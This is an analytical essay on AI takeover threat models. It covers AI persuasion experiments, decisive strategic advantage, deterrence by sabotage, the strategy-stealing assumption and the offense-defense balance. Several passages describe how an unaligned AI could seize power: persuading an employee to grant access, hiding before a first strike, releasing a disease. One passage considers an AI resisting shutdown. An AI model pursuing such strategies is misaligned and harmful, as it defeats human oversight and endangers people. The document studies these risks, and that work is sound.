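Donating costs people money, but it isn't necessarily against their interests if they want to help the charity, so the experiment doesn't directly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. A more direct test would ask people to do something they would clearly regret, such as handing over a password. An AI seeking power might need that kind of help, but small donations and opinions about public policy are weak evidence that it could get it.

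The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. An AI that needed lasting supporters would have to keep talking to them, but a few minutes of influence might be enough if it only needed an employee to grant it access to a computer system once.

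Each conversation had only one persuader, and nobody argued the other side, so this was closer to an unopposed task than to a contest. If a second AI had argued against the first, their effects might have cancelled out, or the participants might have kept their original opinions. The participants also had no AI adviser of their own. They were poor at recognising false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. An adviser that checked facts could help with that, but it would do less against an accurate, one-sided case, because true claims were about as persuasive as false ones.

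Giving both sides the same AI might not make such a contest fair, either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build and control the systems could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

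## When does a lead over rivals become decisive?

In the comparisons so far, both sides have mostly had AI of about the same quality. In practice, one developer builds a better system first and the others follow weeks, months or years later. Bostrom says a developer has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its lead in technology and other areas is large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. A developer could have this advantage and still be too cautious or scrupulous to use it.

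### The argument from a fast takeoff

Bostrom argues that the size of the lead depends on the speed of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project to begin will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts many years, several projects can go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to overpower the rest.

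Bostrom looked at how far apart rivals usually are, using six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted for military or symbolic reasons. The second country reached human spaceflight about one month after the first, satellites after four months, the atomic bomb after 49, and missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads after 60. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

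A takeoff of medium speed may or may not give the leader a decisive advantage. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year, and the leader starts six months before its closest rival. Progress is slow for nine months, until the AI reaches what he calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world do. The rest of the takeoff then lasts three months. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a chance to disable the competing projects and establish a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

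Followers can copy a leader, but Bostrom argues that a follower who drops too far back loses this advantage, because the leader's new ideas no longer fit the follower's older technology. A project that an AI runs by itself may also leak less information, since it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

A reader of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another reader answered that the rival might need time to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its computers. Neither delay sounds very long, but in Bostrom's example a three-month lead is enough to be decisive.

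### What six months is worth

Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every *D* months, and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind the leader. The leader's capability, divided by the rival's, is then

ratio = 2^(*L*/*D*)

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
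| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

At the growth rate that Forethought estimated for AI research effort, a doubling takes about 2.6 months, which falls between the last two columns.

A ratio in capability can't be read as a ratio in power, partly because the ratio depends on the unit of measurement. If one AI can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours and another only two-hour tasks, the first scores eight times as high, but that score doesn't show how often it would beat the other in a lawsuit or a war. If the odds followed the pattern in the board game Hex, an AI with a 2.8-fold lead would win 79% of the time, and one with a 64-fold lead would win over 99% of the time.

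A lead in capability also takes time to turn into power. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, gives the example of nuclear fission, which was discovered in 1938, years before the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. During such a delay, rivals may make the same breakthrough. Wu adds that they need only enough power to block the leader, which usually takes less time than preparing to dominate everyone. This assumption fails for any weapon that is much easier to use than to stop.

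The leader also has to act as one side. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI could together be more productive than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage. If thousands of customers each use the AI for their own purposes, its capability belongs to no single party.

In a guest section of Grace's post, Christiano estimates that a small team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. If productivity rises in step with capability, that takes 13.3 doublings of capability. The team would need a lead of about 13 months if capability doubled every month, nearly four and a half years if it doubled every four months, and 13 years if it doubled every year. By the same reasoning, a developer that already spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase, or a lead of 27 months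 if capability doubled every four months.

One commenter replied that a project could match the world's armies or steal what it needed instead of outproducing the world. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that a firm that suddenly dominated the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing other people's. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

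### Can a slow takeoff produce a decisive lead?

The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a technology project could gain a decisive lead. He started from Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the last 300 years, a country with a 30-year lead in technology could have taken over the world. He guessed that if the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910, it would have been about 400 Elo points stronger than all other countries combined, enough to win about 90% of the time. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it would take only 0.3 to 3 years, and he thought a technology project could plausibly get that far ahead.

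No country kept a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution, because technology leaked. England passed laws to keep its early inventions at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo expected an AI project to keep its secrets better because it is much smaller than a national economy, would have to hide its work for years instead of decades, and could run on investors' money without selling anything. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in the gradual future Christiano described.

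One of his figures looks too high. He imagines a one-year lead shrinking to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That would require progress to be 30 to 300 times faster by then. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo himself later found a bigger mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says his original argument was wrong because he had confused the number of ideas the leader has and its rivals lack with the time the rivals will take to catch up. A leader with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead if its closest rival gains 100 ideas a year. If research then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead.

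He compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a ramp to a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This represents all projects keeping their ideas secret. If instead 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which represents public research, the second car falls only slightly further behind in distance as they speed up, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

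The same problem affects the table of leads above, which keeps the lead at a fixed number of months as capability doubles faster. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rivals. If everything then goes twelve times faster and the lead shrinks in proportion, the leader is only half a month ahead and still 1.4 times as capable, not 64 times as in the table. Faster progress makes a lead more decisive only if the leader can stop the lead from shrinking in proportion.

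Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during such a takeoff. He suggests that a single corporation might keep such a lead if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research when the takeoff began. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano accepts that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that he imagines a company using advanced technology to help it take over the United States government through lobbying and activism, rather than going to war with the country. In his scenarios, AI systems have usually taken over the company first.

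### Would automated AI research widen the gap?

Automated AI research could make a company's lead shrink more slowly. If the company's own AI systems made most of its discoveries and it kept them secret, public research would account for less of its progress. A reader of the review also suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does, so a leader could build up more secrets between leaks. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know if it would help enough.

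The gap also depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path six months behind, and the leader has just become twice as capable as the rival.

- If successive doublings take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, the leader will be nearly nine times as capable as the rival about five months later.
- If they take 6, 12 and 24 months, the leader will be only 19% more capable after three years.

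Bostrom's example is closer to the first case. Wu thinks progress might instead be exponential at first and then slow, letting rivals catch up when the leader reaches a bottleneck. Anthropic's bottleneck in human code review is a reason to expect something nearer the second case until AI can do the reviewing too.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell if the leader has pulled ahead. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" early, using public research while hiding their own. A rival that compared its best system with the leader's latest product would then underestimate the gap. For example, if the leader had kept a new system to itself for six months, a rival that seemed to be three months behind would be nine months behind.

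### The atomic bomb and the conquistadors

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Wu infers that the American lead over the Soviet Union was too small to be decisive. But the United States never tried to take over the world, so its lead may have been decisive anyway. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, takes that view. It says that John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons in 1947 and win automatically, and that the idea was monstrous but the logic was sound.

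A commenter on Grace's post doubted that such an attack would have succeeded. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing capacity, to Germany in 1941–42. In 1945 it had strong air defences, and the Americans had no long-range missiles. Losing a few cities might only have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. Grace adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have found it hard to do so.

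Another commenter observed that a government would probably refuse a 50-50 gamble between world domination and destruction, but that an AI might accept it. If so, we can infer little from American restraint about what an unaligned AI would do with a similar lead. The doubts about whether the attack would have worked still apply.

Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions, the Aztec and the Inca respectively, with a few hundred Spaniards. One of Grace's readers gave this as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, arguing that it wasn't a fluke because it happened twice. Others objected that the Spanish brought diseases to which only they were immune, and that large numbers of local rebels joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them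 and somehow in charge at the end.

His reply deals with the allies but not the diseases. The Spanish spread the diseases by accident, and an AI couldn't count on similar luck. It could release a disease deliberately, but its success would then depend on how well people could defend themselves against biological weapons, and the conquests provide no evidence about that. Because the Spanish had allies, the conquests are also weaker evidence for what a technological lead can do by itself. They show that a small force can win by exploiting its opponents' divisions.

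Both empires were also far behind Spain in military technology. A better comparison for closely matched rivals is Kokotajlo's own claim that any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't resisted. The great powers kept one another in check, but countries much further behind still lost their independence. A balance among the leading AI developers might likewise prevent any of them from dominating the others but fail to protect people who have much weaker AI.

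### Harm without world domination

Sotala (2018) argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI could be extremely dangerous long before it could take over the world. He defines a *major strategic advantage* as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. An AI might gain this advantage by being very good at a single thing, such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. Sotala notes that even ordinary human intelligence can be enough to cause a catastrophe, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

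The presence of rivals can give an AI a reason to attack early. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over the world if it acts today and a 50% chance if it prepares for another year. If it had no rivals, it would do better to wait. But if there is a 95% chance that another AI will act first and ruin its plan, waiting gives it only a 2.5% chance of success, and it does better to act today. (The numbers are invented.)

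Sotala describes "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which several fairly weak systems attack despite poor odds because each expects a stronger one to appear, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI with no plan to rule the world might also break away from its developers to protect itself from more powerful AI systems. Equally capable opponents could therefore make a successful takeover less likely but failed attempts more common.

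Perhaps no AI will ever have a decisive strategic advantage. Individual wealth, business revenue and national power are all very unequally distributed, yet one person, company or country rarely holds more than 80% of the total. If power among AI systems follows a similar pattern, even the strongest will face serious competitors. And an AI that could defeat everyone might still prefer to trade with them. War is wasteful and risky, and if people are too weak to threaten the AI, it gains little by defeating them.

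The first argument depends heavily on comparing companies or countries. Among species, a single one does hold most of the power. The second assumes that the losses from war are large compared with what the winner gains, but they would be comparatively tiny for an AI that hoped to use the resources of the whole solar system. Weak opponents can also become dangerous later by building another AI with different goals. An AI that expected its lead to be temporary would have a particular reason to use it quickly instead of trading.

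### Sabotaging the leader

Countries that can't catch up with a leader could try to slow it down. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into an insurmountable geopolitical advantage. It would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project first, for example by secretly disrupting its AI training or attacking its data centres. If each country expected the other to do this, neither would dare to try for dominance.

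Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is named after mutual assured destruction, the idea that countries avoid nuclear war because each could retaliate after an attack. It relies instead on the threat of sabotage, which rivals have to carry out while the leader is still vulnerable. Suppose a rival takes three months to discover a breakthrough, decide what to do and act. In that time, the leader's capability will grow by 19% if it doubles every year, or eightfold if it doubles every month. The threat is therefore least reliable in a fast takeoff, when a small lead is most dangerous.

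Critics have also questioned whether rivals would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal's supporters admit. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but a better training method might need no new buildings. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the proposal assumes that there is a level of progress rivals can monitor and interrupt, and that interrupting it would prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI concludes that the original proposal is unlikely to provide effective or stable deterrence. Wildeford is similarly doubtful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

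Hendrycks and Khoja argue that countries would be likely to threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. Without such measures, the threats could lead to war. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that if Russia learned America would have nuclear weapons within a year, it would either surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the American programme. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that countries would feel the same temptation with AI, but they might not find a rival's project in time to sabotage it.

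Bostrom mentions that a project far enough ahead might also be able to sabotage its competitors' attempts to catch up. If the leading AI were the best at hacking, its developer could damage rival projects more easily than they could damage its own, and a lead of a few months could become much longer.

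## Does a majority with equally good AI keep its share of influence?

When neither side has a decisive lead, the side with more resources should do better. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano asks how much better. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99% and have equally capable AI. Would humans end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future?

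Christiano thinks a majority with equally good AI should expect to keep roughly its share of influence if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, meaning that humans have an equivalent for each of an opposing AI's strategies. The humans' influence also has to be flexible, so they can decide later how to use it, because people don't yet know what they will want in the distant future.

The name comes from a proof in game theory that applies to Hex, the board game in Jones's experiments. Suppose the player who moves second had a winning strategy. The first player could put a token anywhere and then follow the same strategy, as if moving second. An extra token never hurts in Hex, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must have a winning strategy. But the proof doesn't show what that strategy is, so the first player still has to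 find good moves.

### Ninety-nine players against one

Christiano's case relies on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit Sum Games*, which studies games where players compete for nonnegative shares that add up to 1. The shares depend on the actions all the players choose and possibly on facts that nobody knows yet. The game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares.

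Suppose the AI is one of 100 players and the other 99 are humans. Each human chooses an action by the same method as the AI. If the AI chooses at random with certain probabilities, each human makes a separate random choice with the same probabilities. The players are then interchangeable, so they all have the same expected share of influence. Since the shares add up to 100%, each player's expected share is 1%, and the humans' combined expected share is 99%.

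Taylor proves more generally that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total if it knows how the others choose. The humans don't need to know in advance which resources will be valuable, and the 99 players don't have to coordinate with one another.

In Tullock's formula, each contestant's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power *r*, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all contestants. If the humans fight as a single side 99 times as strong as the AI, they win 91% of the time at *r* = 0.5 and 99.99% at *r* = 2. If they enter as 99 separate contestants, each as strong as the AI, one of them wins 99% of the time, whatever the value of *r*.

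Humanity's 99% share is an average over possible outcomes. In a contest with a single winner, the AI has a 1% chance of getting everything, and so does each of the 99 human groups. One human group would probably win, and the other 98 would get nothing. Most people could therefore lose their influence even if humanity's expected share stayed at 99%.

A reader of Taylor's post showed that smaller majorities can also do worse than their size suggests. Suppose five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays $1, and those who picked the less popular one divide the money. Two allies choose different colours. If the other three all choose blue, they lose $3 between them. If two choose blue and one chooses red, they pay $2 and receive $1.50. The three lose either way, even though they are 60% of the players, because two of them can copy the pair but the third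 has no partner. A 99-to-1 majority doesn't have this problem, because it divides evenly into groups the size of the minority.

Taylor's argument holds only if the two sides are in symmetric positions, the total they compete for is fixed, and the majority can copy the minority's strategy. Copying can be difficult because the best way to gain resources depends on where someone starts. If an AI grows rich by buying cheap land near its own power station, a group on another continent has to copy the reasoning behind the purchase instead of the purchase itself. Taylor says it isn't obvious how to extract that reasoning from another agent's behaviour.

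### Why use an assumption that isn't strictly true?

Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and looks for ways it could fail. He doesn't claim that the real world meets these conditions exactly. The assumption works best for ordinary resource gathering. If an unaligned AI finds a good way to make money, an aligned AI can do the same and put the money in a different bank account. The total amount of resources is also roughly fixed over the very long run, because most of the resources anyone could ever use are around distant stars, and nothing people do now will create more.

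Some strategies work by helping allies, such as doing business only with people who share one's values. A majority can copy those too, since it has at least as many potential allies. Other strategies are harder to copy. In a parliament with obscure procedures, a clever manoeuvre might favour one set of values and have no equivalent for the other side. People might then have to set up a different parliament.

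Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Ten of them break one of Taylor's three conditions or a fourth condition implicit in her model, that every player wants only a larger share.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Humans can copy the AI's strategy | Aligning AI is hard; institutions also drift from people's goals; simple goals are easier to coordinate around |
| The sides are in similar positions | Humans are easier to kill; humans are easier to manipulate; some values are easier to argue for; human values change between generations |
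| The total is fixed | An AI can threaten to destroy things that others value; a reckless AI can accept more risk of extinction |
| Both sides care only about long-run influence | Humans want other things too |

The remaining one concerns influence over civilisations inside computer simulations, and it is much more speculative.

### When humans can't copy the strategy

Christiano worries most about alignment failing. If every highly capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent plan for someone who wanted paperclips but useless to everyone else.

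Partial failure would change the starting shares. Suppose AI systems that secretly work for the other side control a fifth of the resources that humans nominally control. Humans then actually start with about 79%, and the symmetry argument implies only that they can keep that share. Christiano also worries that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

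Humans would lose less influence if their aligned AI were merely less efficient. If safety measures made it half as effective at turning resources into influence, their expected share would fall from 99% to 98%. The loss would be much larger if the inefficiency slowed humans' growth every year.

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a different problem in an exchange with Christiano in the post's comments. He argued that an unaligned AI can plan directly for its own long-term goal, while Christiano's aligned AI defers to its users, who may not understand which resources will matter or may reject a good strategy because it is too subtle for them. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may see that the program is getting better positions, but can't stop it without letting another program that plays to win choose every move.

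Christiano replied that an AI can defer to its users without waiting for instructions like "start a car company". Users can ask it to make money and keep them in control of the money, or to acquire influence they can use later. The AI would then use everything an unaligned AI knows about which resources are valuable. Even if it understood nothing else about its users, it could pursue whatever is useful for a wide range of long-term goals.

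This reply solves much of the copying problem, but users then have to trust the AI's judgement about what they want. Christiano meant what people would want after reflection, which may differ from what they say they want. Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist being switched off if it believed that its users, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano expected a well-calibrated AI to be right about such cases on average. The two didn't settle the matter. An AI that waits for its users to understand every move is easier to control but will be slower than its rival, like the firm whose human executive reviews every decision.

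### Human fragility and shared losses

Even a perfectly loyal AI has to keep its users alive. An unaligned AI could release an engineered disease or destroy the food supply, and neither would work against the AI itself. Humans could attack its electricity and computers, but their own AI systems need those too.

Protecting people might take only a small share of the humans' resources. If they used 1% on shelters, medicine and stored food, and this worked, they would still have about 98 times as much left as the AI. But the shelters might have to be sealed against outside messages as well as germs, because if an AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, an opponent can redirect the AI by changing what that person wants.

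One reader objected that the AI with 1% could hide until it was ready to kill nearly everyone in a single strike. Humans with overwhelming force could strike first, but only if they knew that the AI existed and where it was. Their 99% would not help if the AI attacked before they could use it. The severity of this problem depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending.

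An AI can also gain from a threat it never carries out, if its opponent cares more than it does about avoiding destruction. Suppose a cautious side values winning at 3, losing at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. A reckless side values winning at 3 and both losing and mutual destruction at 0. The cautious side moves first, then the reckless side, and each can attack, wait or surrender. An attack has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying everyone. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

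If the cautious side waits, the reckless side will attack, because attacking is worth 1.8 to it (60% of 3) and waiting is worth only 1.5. The cautious side would then have a 60% chance of losing and a 40% chance of destruction, so waiting is worth only 1.2 to it. Attacking is worth 1.8 to it and surrendering is worth 2, so it surrenders. The reckless side therefore wins without a fight, even though both sides have the same weapons and reason equally well. Moving second doesn't help the cautious side, because the reckless side then attacks immediately.

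If the cautious side valued defeat at less than 1.8, it would attack instead of surrendering. Many people would consider permanent rule by an unaligned AI almost as bad as extinction, so the example may fit two human governments better than humans and an AI. An AI could still make surrender more attractive by credibly promising to leave people alive and comfortable.

### Coordination

Taylor's argument requires each of the 99 human groups to pursue influence as effectively as the AI does, though the groups don't have to agree with one another. Each group is one per cent of humanity, or about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. A single AI, or many copies with the same goal, might pursue influence more consistently than 80 million people who disagree about what they want and have to follow laws and customs.

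Capable AI could help people negotiate and keep agreements, but it would help least with disagreements about goals. Simple goals are easier to agree on. A thousand systems that all want more factories can measure their success by counting factories, while people who want a good society have to agree on what that means before they can tell whether a plan is working. Christiano similarly argues that companies and governments find it easier to pursue things they can measure.

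Small groups can also leave larger ones to carry out projects that benefit everyone. Suppose humans hold 99 units of resources and the AI holds one, and a project that uses two units would remove a 10% risk of losing everything. The project protects 9.9 units of expected resources for the humans and only 0.1 for the AI, so the humans have reason to supply both units, while the AI has reason to supply nothing. The humans would then have 97 units to the AI's one, which is still about 99% of the total. One such project makes little difference, but a long series of them would shift the balance of resources toward the AI. The outcome is worse if the human groups also wait for one another to contribute and the project never happens.

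### Spending and saving

People spend money on things besides long-run influence, such as food, holidays and their children, while an AI with a single long-term goal might invest everything in that influence. Suppose humans have 99 units of resources and the AI has one. If humans devote only a tenth of theirs to long-run influence, they have 9.9 units against the AI's one, and the AI's share rises from 1% to 1/10.9, or about 9%.

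Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage. If humans set aside their 9.9 units and invest them as skillfully as the AI invests its own, both funds grow at the same rate and the AI's share stays at 9%. Dai thought this answer was too quick, because people might conclude after careful thought that they should have cared far more about the long run, and by then they would have lost much of what they could have had.

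The advantage is one-time only if people protect the fund from later spending. Suppose both sides instead earn 5% a year on everything they own, and the AI reinvests all its earnings while humans reinvest a tenth. The AI's resources then grow by 5% a year and the humans' by 0.5%. Starting from 1%, the AI would have half of everything after about 105 years. A permanent difference in saving can therefore overturn a majority that looks safe in a single contest, even if the AI is no more intelligent than its opponents.

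### Agents that want only to expand

An AI that saves everything usually plans to use its wealth eventually. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith considers agents that never do, and that value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. He calls them "locust-like", though he later regretted the name and suggested "power maximizer".

Carlsmith assumes that people have solved technical alignment, so AI systems do the work and human values direct it. He compares this to a parent hiring a guard who is stronger than the parent but protects the parent's children. If people's guards are as capable as an ordinary unaligned AI, that AI has no obvious advantage. One side wants paperclips and the other wants happy people, but until they use their resources for those goals, both can do exactly the same things.

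An expansion-only agent breaks this symmetry because it can do things its rivals would consider wasteful. In Carlsmith's example, it burns most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted paperclips wouldn't do this unless it had to, since it could use the galaxy's material to make them.

In a simple model, two sides each own half of a galaxy and race for a second one. Each burns some of its resources, and its share of the new galaxy equals its share of the total burned (Tullock's formula with *r* = 1). If both also value what they keep, each does best by burning half its resources, and they split the new galaxy equally. Both would be better off if they agreed to burn less, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements.

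If one side cares only about expansion, it burns all its resources in the race for the new galaxy. The other side's best response is to burn about 41% of its own resources, which gets it just 29% of the new galaxy. It can't negotiate a slower race, because the expansion-only side likes burning resources. It could burn everything as well, but would then have nothing left from the first galaxy to use for anything it values.

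Physics determines how much burning would help. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and shortens a journey by only 0.9%. But on a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, roughly 2.5 million light years away, the faster ship would arrive about 23,000 years earlier.

A commenter on the talk replied that there was about an 80% chance that defence would dominate in space. On that view, even unrestrained expansion-only agents would destroy only about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics but is surprised by how confident people are that space warfare favours the defender. Easy defence would protect the galaxies people already held, but it would also make arriving first more valuable, because whoever took an empty galaxy could keep it. The same commenter listed a rush to launch probes as a separate way for cautious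 people to lose.

Carlsmith admits that he chose the rival to target the strategy-stealing assumption's weak point. It would be surprising if the assumption held against every possible set of values, and real competitors may not want expansion for its own sake. But he also mentions milder versions of the same disadvantage. People may refuse to lie or exploit others when their rivals will, or may stop to consider whether a strategy causes suffering while a less reflective rival goes ahead.

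His tentative answer is to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful, which may mean restricting growth, military power or space settlement. He finds this frightening because whoever enforces the limits might become a tyrant, or lock the world into a bad way of doing things.

### Stopping the minority

Humans don't have to match an unaligned AI if they can stop it. In Christiano's original case, they could get more than 99% of the influence by agreeing to shut the AI down. The AI has no equivalent strategy, because only a majority can always copy the other side's strategies.

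In an extreme example from Taylor, players choose a number from 1 to 1,000, and only those who choose the most popular number get anything. A majority secretly picks a number at random, and all its members choose it. Each outsider has one chance in a thousand of guessing correctly, so the outsiders together expect at most 0.1% of the total, even if they are almost half the players. The plan fails if an outsider discovers the number, and Taylor notes that a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse.

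Outside games, a majority could refuse to sell computing power to an AI, seize its money or cut off its electricity. People could do this without understanding the AI's plans, so Dai's objection is much weaker here. But they would have to find the AI, agree to act against it and do so before it could retaliate.

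## Does equal capability protect the defender?

A defender whose AI is as good as the attacker's can still lose, because the attacker may need to breach only one of the many targets the defender has to protect. Suppose a government has to protect 100 power stations, and each has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack. If all 100 are attacked and the outcomes are independent, the chance that every station holds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the government has about a 63% chance of losing at least one. To cut that risk to 1%, it would have to make each station about 99.99% reliable.

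Sometimes the attacker has the harder job. Suppose an attack takes five steps, such as stealing a password and then getting past an alarm, and the defender blocks each step half the time. The attacker succeeds only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

In many conflicts, the attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, but every step of that attempt must work. Suppose an attacker can try all 100 power stations, and each attempt takes five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 96%. With ten steps, it falls to 9%. A defender with many targets can therefore gain a lot by adding barriers, even unreliable ones.

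These figures assume failures are independent, which they often aren't. If all the stations run the same software, one flaw may let the attacker into every station. If one stolen password opens all five barriers, they protect the station no better than a single barrier. The harm from a failure also varies. A country can survive losing one power station out of 100, but a single release of a sufficiently deadly and contagious disease could be a catastrophe.

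### Measuring the balance

Political scientists measure the offense-defense balance in more than one way. For wars over territory, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3 to 1.

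One measure the political scientist Van Evera suggests is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a country with comparable resources. This is closer to the question about matched AI because it is the chance that an attack succeeds when the two sides are equal. Van Evera adds that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so by "offense dominant" he means only that conquest is easier than usual. But he is writing about armies that have to take and hold land, which hackers and diseases don't.

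Both measures leave out the advantage of striking first. If two sides have equal forces and equally good AI, and one destroys half of the other's forces in a surprise attack, the attacker is then twice as strong as its opponent. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on what happens if many groups control advanced AI, argues that the first group to attack would probably win, by hiding while its AI rapidly improved its own intelligence and weapons. This strategy would work only if no other group noticed those improvements.

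### When both sides get stronger

In Tullock's formula, a contest between equals stays at 50–50 no matter how strong both become. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that equal growth can change the outcome when the attacker chooses where to strike. In the paper's two main models, equal growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

The first model is an invasion across a border with ten crossings. At most 10,000 soldiers can usefully fight for each side at any one crossing. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker fills as many crossings as it can and loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. The table shows the results when the armies are the same size.

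| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each crossing | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the attacker can outnumber the defender ten to one at a single crossing. But only 10,000 attackers can fit at a crossing, so a defender with 50,000 soldiers can place enough at every crossing to stop them. In the model, even an attacker with twice as many soldiers as the defender would then fail.

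Garfinkel and Dafoe give the fall of France in 1940 as an example. France had fortified part of its eastern border but hadn't extended the fortifications to cover Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed it.

Their second model concerns flaws in software. An attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't found, which security researchers call zero days. If a system has *N* flaws and each side searches at random, the attacker can expect to hold

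*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

zero days, where *A* and *D* are the numbers of flaws that the attacker and the defender have found. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has about 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, it has about 25. If each finds 90, it is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it has none.

We can treat better AI as an increase in both *A* and *D*. Equal improvements in AI would then make software less safe before they made it safer, and defenders might benefit only after large improvements. If one zero day is enough for a disaster, a defender who has found 99 of 100 flaws is still at high risk, because an equally thorough attacker has a 99% chance of knowing the one the defender missed. But AI tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which Garfinkel and Dafoe say would help the defender.

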